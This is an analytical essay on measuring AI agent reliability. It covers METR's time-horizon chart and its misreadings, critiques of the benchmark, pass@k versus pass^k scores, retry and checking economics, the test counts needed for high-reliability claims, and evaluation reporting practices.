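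Later that month, The Indian Express carried a feature, apparently from the New York Times, about METR's chart. According to the feature, the length of task that an agent could "complete reliably" had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every three to four. An agent that succeeds half the time isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. The doubling times are still roughly right, because METR has found that 80% horizons grow at a similar rate to 50% ones. The word "reliably" is more misleading when applied to a particular length, such as the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

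The feature says elsewhere that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace. It also quotes Witkin calling METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". The feature therefore includes several of the main objections, but its description of the method leaves out the failed runs and the fitted curve, which are needed to explain where the 50% comes from.

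METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates in May 2026, with a lower limit of 16 hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model had completed "some tasks" of roughly 16 hours and that the measurement was noisy. But it described METR's tests as "difficult real-world tasks", whereas METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real work.

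One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) first defines the horizon well, including the 50% success rate and the condition that the AI gets only one prompt. A few lines later, it says that by April 2026 "an AI could do 17 hours of human work", which omits the success rate and presents METR's lower limit as an exact figure. The number may come from the newsletter's count of eight doublings since GPT-4, because doubling four minutes eight times gives 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours.

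MIT Technology Review covered the subject again on November 20, 2026, when METR released its updated chart. Newsroom America summarized the magazine's report the same day. The summary repeated the warning that people often misinterpret the chart, but described the chart as showing the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete", without giving a success rate. Faisal's article appeared two days later under the headline "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", followed by a warning that AI still fails at judgment. Both articles put the doubling time on the original chart at about four months, but the 2025 paper gave 212 days, or seven months. The four-month estimates came later.

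### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in three hours, while one that gets stuck could run for 12 hours and produce nothing. Some writers mistake the horizon for the time an agent can keep working. In May 2026, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a newsletter for investors, told readers that METR had tracked how long AI systems can work "before making mistakes", and that some could now stay on track for nearly an hour.

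The newsletter gave readers the wrong idea of what the chart measures, and its one-hour figure was also more than a year out of date. That was the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR had since measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the figure understated what the newest models could do.

A more serious mistake is to treat the 50% horizon as the length of task an agent can safely be given. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that an agent with a 50% horizon of X hours can't simply take over all tasks shorter than X hours. If errors are damaging and hard to detect, he says, an agent may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth using.

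Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate, because a better agent tends to fail in more complicated ways. Suppose an old agent needs help ten times during a project, for 20 minutes each time, and a new one needs help five times, for 40 minutes each time. A person spends 200 minutes helping in both cases.

People can also mistake the share of tasks an agent completes for its chance of completing their own task. Of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

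The difference matters to someone deciding whether to try again. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks. Its first attempt then also has a 50% chance of success across all three groups. But two thirds of its failures come from tasks it never completes, and one third come from mixed tasks. After one failure, a second attempt therefore has a 1/3 × 1/2 chance of success, or about 17%.

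When a score combines many attempts, readers may mistake the best result for a typical one, as they could with OpenAI's exam ranking for o1 or xAI's disputed chart for Grok 3. METR's time horizons don't have this problem, because METR counts every run separately rather than only the best of six.

A horizon measured on software may not apply to other work, though readers may also assume that it does. When METR applied its method elsewhere, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, which has a software horizon of nearly five hours, its horizon for operating a computer this way would be three to seven minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

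### The dispute over METR's chart

Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects most strongly to the 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to the excitement over Mythos Preview, he calls it arbitrary and low. He argues that readers can learn nothing from a chart that uses it about reliability, which he sees as the main problem with generative AI. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart because METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure it. Marcus replies that this is true only at 50%, and that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required a success rate of 80% or 95%.

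He is right about the 80% horizon. Published estimates for the model are between three and four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. A 99% horizon is harder to measure. Kwa estimates that it would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, and METR's whole set had 228 tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99^300), so even a perfect score would only just rule out a failure rate of 1%.

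50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so Marcus goes too far when he says that the chart doesn't address reliability at all. But a particular model can improve on one and not the other. Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon while its 80% horizon stayed close to those of older models, though METR's two-parameter curve may partly explain this.

Witkin is more concerned with whether the tasks resemble real work. He takes most of his evidence on this from Kwa and colleagues' own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. In these tasks, agents don't have to cooperate or compete with others, they seldom have to make the best use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the work. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

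Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The result does correct the impression that the main chart describes ordinary engineering work. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. But the 30% figure comes from models released by early 2025, the best of which had an overall horizon of about an hour, so it doesn't show how well the models of 2026 handle messy tasks.

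Witkin also suspects that models had memorized some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions. He could check 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks used for the chart. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could therefore have learned answers in training, but this evidence doesn't show whether they did or how much it raised their scores.

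His other complaint is that METR paid people by the hour to do the tasks, so they earned more if they worked slowly. The bonuses partly offset this. People who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for that task, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. For someone paid $80 an hour on a task that took two hours on average, the bonuses would be $80 and $160. An extra hour would earn them another $80 but could lose them the $160. So people with a chance of being fastest had a reason to hurry, the others had a reason to take their time, and it's hard to say which effect was stronger.

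In his note, Kwa concedes many of the limitations that critics raise. He says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still defends the study because its most important results were the growth rate and the projection that the trend would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in 2030, rather than any one model's exact horizon. Since METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even large errors in the human times would have little effect on the growth rate.

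An independent check supports him on this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

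ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and horizons would have doubled faster than METR's chart shows.

METR's defense works well against doubts about the growth rate on tasks like its own. It doesn't answer Marcus's point about reliability, because someone who wants to use Opus 4.5 next week needs to know how often it succeeds now. It also doesn't show that agents are improving equally fast at messier work. Kwa himself says this is difficult to test because AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark with automatic grading tends to overestimate real-world performance.

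### Forecasts from the trend

Forecasters can tolerate errors in a single horizon much better than users can. Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have to double 5.1 times to reach 167 hours. That would take 36 months if it doubled every seven months, and 20 months if it doubled every four. If the starting horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would shift by only about five to eight months.

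Longer forecasts depend more on assumptions. Kwa discusses a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In this model, each doubling of the time horizon can take less time than the one before. Changing the setting that controls this speed-up can move the predicted date of the first AI able to fully automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa notes that there is little data for choosing it.

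It's also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, but most human projects that last months do. METR's data can't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares such forecasts with what AI companies report about their own research. He calculates that the 80% time horizons implied by *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference comes from comparing experts' working times with contractors'.

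Naam's comparison of growth rates avoids some of that problem, because a constant difference in human times would cancel out. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This slower growth is a better reason to doubt that METR's trend applies to everyday research, although four months is a short time and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

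Goel complains that AI safety researchers are making "huge updates" to their forecasts and research priorities because of the chart, but he offers no survey to show how common this is. Forecasters can also change their minds quickly without misreading anything. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee describes making predictions on January 14 and finding within weeks that the ones about software were much too cautious. The employee correctly describes Opus 4.5 as succeeding "around half the time" on tasks of about five hours.

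### What people believe about AI performance

The press cases show what journalists wrote, so any effect on readers' beliefs is an inference. The experiments below tested how people judge a model from examples of its work or from a stated accuracy, not from pass@k, pass^k or a time horizon.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people a question that a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked how they thought it would do on another. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people trusted it with questions it got wrong.

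The same thing could happen with agents. Someone who watches an agent complete a programming job that would take a person 12 hours might reasonably expect it to manage a ten-minute job on a website. That expectation could easily be wrong, because METR found much shorter horizons for visual computer use.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested how a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Participants made predictions, saw the model's predictions and could then revise their own. Their trust was affected by both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they observed. A published score may therefore matter most to people who have never used the agent, such as an executive deciding whether to buy it.

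People can use a tool on their own work and still misjudge whether it helps, though. The Indian Express describes a randomized trial in which METR tested how AI tools affected software developers' speed in 2025. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% more slowly. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools probably did speed developers up by about 20%. The 2025 trial measured speed rather than success rates.

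In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. OpenAI estimates that these agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The researchers may still be right to value the agents this highly, because an expert who can quickly spot a bad result may benefit greatly from an agent that often fails, though a customer who can't check the work may not.

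## Turning a published score into a decision about one job

Before delegating a job, a user needs to know how often the agent succeeds, whether anyone can check its work, how serious a failure would be and how often the job will come up. Which score to use depends on the answers.

| Situation | Score to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sound checker exists, and failed attempts are cheap and harmless | Pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the user will pay for | Repairing code that has thorough tests |
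| The agent gets one attempt at one job | Pass@1, with results for the most similar tasks | Researching a report |
| The agent handles the same kinds of request over and over | Pass^k beside the average success rate | Serving an online shop's customers |
| One failure could do serious damage | No score by itself | Moving a large sum of money |

A benchmark's average gives only a first guess at an agent's chance of success on a single job, because success can depend heavily on the type of work, as it did for OpenAI's research agents. A time horizon can also give a first guess if the job resembles METR's tasks and the user knows roughly how long it would take a person.

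If the agent fails, the user should lower the estimate of its chance of success before trying again. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) reanalyzes four runs of GPT-5, in the OpenHands coding harness, on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 59.7% of the tasks, and allowing a second raised this to 66.1%, so the second attempt solved about 16% of the tasks the first had failed. The third attempt solved about 7% of the tasks still unsolved, and the fourth about 5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 97% of them, but they solved only 70%.

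The average loss per job is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure, so an agent that fails 1% of the time at a job where failure costs $1 million loses $10,000 per job on average. A benchmark can help estimate the failure rate, but it counts a small mistake and a disaster as the same failure. Users can often reduce the possible damage more easily than the failure rate, for instance by having a person approve each payment.

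Retrying can cause damage too, because a tool sometimes completes an action and then returns an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested this on a task that involved activating a customer's account. An agent that retried after errors without checking duplicated the action in 20% of runs when faults were mild and 72% when they were severe. When the agent checked whether the action had gone through before retrying, the rates fell to 0% and 20%.

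### Retries with an imperfect checker

Suppose a user allows three attempts per job and can always tell whether an attempt succeeded. Agent B, which has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, finishes 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of its jobs. Agent A, which always fails the same half of the tasks, still finishes 50%.

Now suppose the checker accepts every good result but misses one failure in ten. If either agent makes one attempt at each of 1,000 jobs, it produces about 500 good results and 500 failures. The checker accepts all the good results and 50 of the failures, so 50 of the 550 accepted results, or 9.1%, are wrong. In general, if p is the agent's success rate and f is the share of failures that the checker accepts, the share of accepted results that are wrong after one attempt is

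f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

A result that passes the same checker is much more likely to be correct if it comes from a better agent. The share of accepted results that are wrong is 1.1% when the agent succeeds 90% of the time and 47% when it succeeds 10% of the time.

With more attempts, the results for Agents A and B diverge.

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted results |
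|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, one attempt | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9.1% |
| Agent A, up to three attempts | 50% | 14% | 36% | 21.3% |
| Agent B, up to three attempts | 83% | 8% | 9% | 9.1% |

Agent A retries only the tasks it can't do, so the extra attempts add no good results and give the checker more chances to accept a bad one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites 2024 research that found this problem in code generation, where wrong programs that pass the tests limit what resampling can achieve and the best number of attempts is often small. The share of wrong programs that pass also varies with the model's accuracy, so a user who measures f with one model can't assume it will be the same for another.

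### When delegation pays

Attempts and checks cost money, and so do the mistakes that get through. Let c be the cost of an attempt, v the cost of a check and K the largest number of attempts. The checker accepts an attempt with probability a = p + f(1 − p), so the expected cost of attempts and checks is

(c + v) × (1 − (1 − a)^K) / a

The fraction is the expected number of attempts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a formula of the same form. The full cost of delegating also includes the cost of doing the job by hand when the checker accepts nothing, and the cost of any wrong results it accepts. Delegation pays if the total is less than the cost of having a person do the job from the start. If p varies between tasks, the user has to calculate the cost for each kind of task and then average those costs.

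Suppose a programmer charges $100 to fix a bug and always gets it right. An agent's attempt costs $3. A check costs $10 and misses one bad fix in ten, and each bad fix it misses costs $300 later. If every attempt fails the check, the programmer does the job.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $73 | $101 |
| Agent B | $73 | $55 |

Retries save another $18 per job with Agent B, but with Agent A they turn a $27 saving into a small loss. The two agents have the same average score, so a user who sees only that score can't tell whether to retry.

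The answer also depends on the $300 cost of a bad repair. With one attempt, delegating to either agent pays if a bad repair costs less than $840. With three attempts, the limit is still $840 for Agent B but falls to about $291 for Agent A. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of limit the break-even defect cost and recommends publishing it, because readers know their own stakes better than a researcher does. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

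Huang's rule for deciding whether to allow another attempt is to compare the value of a finished job with the cost of each *additional* finished job. In the OpenHands data, each extra task solved on the second attempt costs $3.02, on the third $6.96 and on the fourth $10.14. The average cost per solved task rises much less, from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four.

Those figures assume that the benchmark's own tests check each repair for free and without error. If a programmer earning $60 an hour needed ten minutes to check each repair, the check would cost $10, while the attempt costs about $0.42. Each extra task solved would then cost about $66 on the second attempt and $220 on the fourth.

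Checking also limits how much time an agent can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. It estimated the time saved if an expert reviews the model's work, has the model try again if the work isn't good enough, and does the job by hand if the model still fails. With review and rework included, GPT-5 made the experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Lijo contrasts these results with OpenAI's announcement, which described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. Even if every output had been acceptable, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times, so a better model can't exceed that unless its work is also quicker to review.

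### How much testing a high claim needs

A user can skip checking the agent's work if it hardly ever fails, but establishing this takes many tests. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 0.99^n chance of succeeding n times in a row. That chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 successes without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99%. A common shortcut for finding the number of successes needed is to divide 3 by the failure rate one wants to rule out. Lijo credits this shortcut to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

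| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An agent needs a true success rate well above the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 99.9%, it would complete 299 runs without a failure about 74% of the time.

The runs also have to cover enough different tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of the tasks in a line of work and never fails on the rest. If an evaluator picks 30 tasks and runs each ten times, the agent has a 74% chance of completing all 300 runs, because the sample probably won't include a task it can't do. With 300 different tasks, each run once, the chance is 5%. For the same reason, METR's Thomas Kwa wants about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% time horizon. If faulty tasks limited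 even the best models to 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

Lijo works out when a user could reasonably stop checking. In his example, the user needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and ten to repair it. An error that gets through loses the user 600 minutes. Checking is worth the time only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. They would have to start the count again for a new model or a different kind of job.

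Trusting an agent too much can let errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings. When he gave the reviewer an error rate for the drafts that was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used only one model as the reviewer and doesn't show how people would behave, but it's a good reason to worry about scores that exaggerate an agent's reliability.

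### Confidence intervals for repeated runs

Ten runs of one task tell an evaluator less about an agent's general ability than single runs of ten tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's hierarchical model, from November 2026, builds this into the confidence interval. It assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some larger population, that each task has its own success rate p, and that runs of the same task are independent draws with that probability. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

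Var(p) / M + E[p(1 − p)] / (M × N)

The numerators are the between-task and within-task variances described earlier. More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the model with simulated results for 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the average was 48.25%. The table shows 95% intervals based on their standard errors.

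| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the variation between runs of these 20 tasks | 2.0 points | 44% to 52% |
| Include the variation between tasks | 7.3 points | 34% to 63% |
| Treat all 400 runs as separate tasks | 2.5 points | 43% to 53% |

The interval from 44% to 52% is for the agent's average on these 20 tasks, and the interval from 34% to 63% is for its average on the wider population of tasks they came from. The last row is calculated as if runs of the same task were unrelated, which makes the estimate for the wider population look about three times as precise as it is.

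NIST, the US standards agency, draws the same distinction in its *New Report*, published in February 2026. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the broader set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This can give narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions.

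None of these intervals covers a single new job. In the simulation, the success rate on a new task could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even if the evaluator knew the average exactly.

### What a useful report includes

A reader can do most of these calculations if the evaluator publishes the number of runs and successes for each task and explains how the harness combined the runs. The evaluator should also give an interval and say whether it covers only the benchmark or similar tasks as well. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing pass@1 beside pass@k and pass^k. The table gives all three scores for two of the agents they ran on SWE-bench Verified.

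| Agent | Pass^5 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

A user with good tests and five attempts per task could get a working fix from DeepSWE-preview for over half of these tasks, but the agent would solve fewer than one in six of them on all five attempts.

Results for each task can reveal problems that don't show up in any of the three averages. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on the business tasks in Thinkingbox, a benchmark for agents. On the 104 banking support tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those drops are probably noise, but a bank that switched to the new version for its higher average could find that the model had become worse at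 a request the bank handles every day.

### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to repeated runs is their cost, which is manageable for short coding tasks. At the OpenHands price of $0.42 per attempt, one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs about $208. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical noise, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those runs would cost about $1,900 and $7,500 per agent. The researchers accept that this is a burden for academic groups but argue that bad decisions based on noisy scores cost more in the long run.

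Repeating long or hard tasks can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost $26,100, so nine such runs would cost about $235,000. Human grading also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Evaluators can get more from the same budget by spreading the runs over more tasks. If success rates vary as much as in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, 400 runs give these standard errors for the average on similar tasks:

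| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 6.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.5 points |
| 200 tasks, 2 runs each | 2.9 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.5 points |

Two runs per task are a good compromise, because they lose little precision and are enough to estimate pass^2 and the within-task variance. But this design needs many tasks, and long ones are expensive to write and time. An evaluator with few tasks could run all of them once and repeat a random sample. Running 500 tasks once and 50 of them nine more times takes 950 runs, compared with 5,000 for running every task ten times, and still gives a rough idea of how consistent the agent is.

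Testing two agents on the same tasks also reduces the number of runs needed to compare them, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. On the booking tasks in Thinkingbox, the original and retrained Qwen models had standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If each had attempted a different set of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would have been about 4.8 points. Milletarì and Kundu compared them task by task and got a standard error of 1.1 points for the gap.

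A test of whether an agent is highly reliable can stop at the agent's first failure. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will, on average, first fail on its tenth run, so an evaluator who requires 299 successes in a row will seldom need to complete all 299 runs.

Evaluators can also check whether an agent acts consistently. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares the sequences of actions an agent takes when the instructions or environment change in ways that shouldn't affect the task, and finds that this detects instability much better than pass@1 does. The comparison can show a developer where an agent's behavior starts to change, but it can't replace the success rate, because different sequences can reach the right result.

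Testing a claim of 99% reliability on week-long jobs remains impractical. A user who delegates such a job should assume the agent may fail and plan to review its work.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely give the number of runs behind a score, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra omits it. But METR gives it, along with confidence intervals. So do Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, who sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample.

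Recent papers also differ in the score they report. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports pass@1 averaged over eight evaluation runs. *HarnessX* (2026) reports pass@2 as its main score, which isn't comparable with single-attempt results. It states this choice clearly and counts crashes and timeouts as failures.

NIST has drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations that could make reporting more uniform. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalizing results beyond what the benchmark covers. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone isn't enough and that evaluators should make reliability a goal from the start. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, but called their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.
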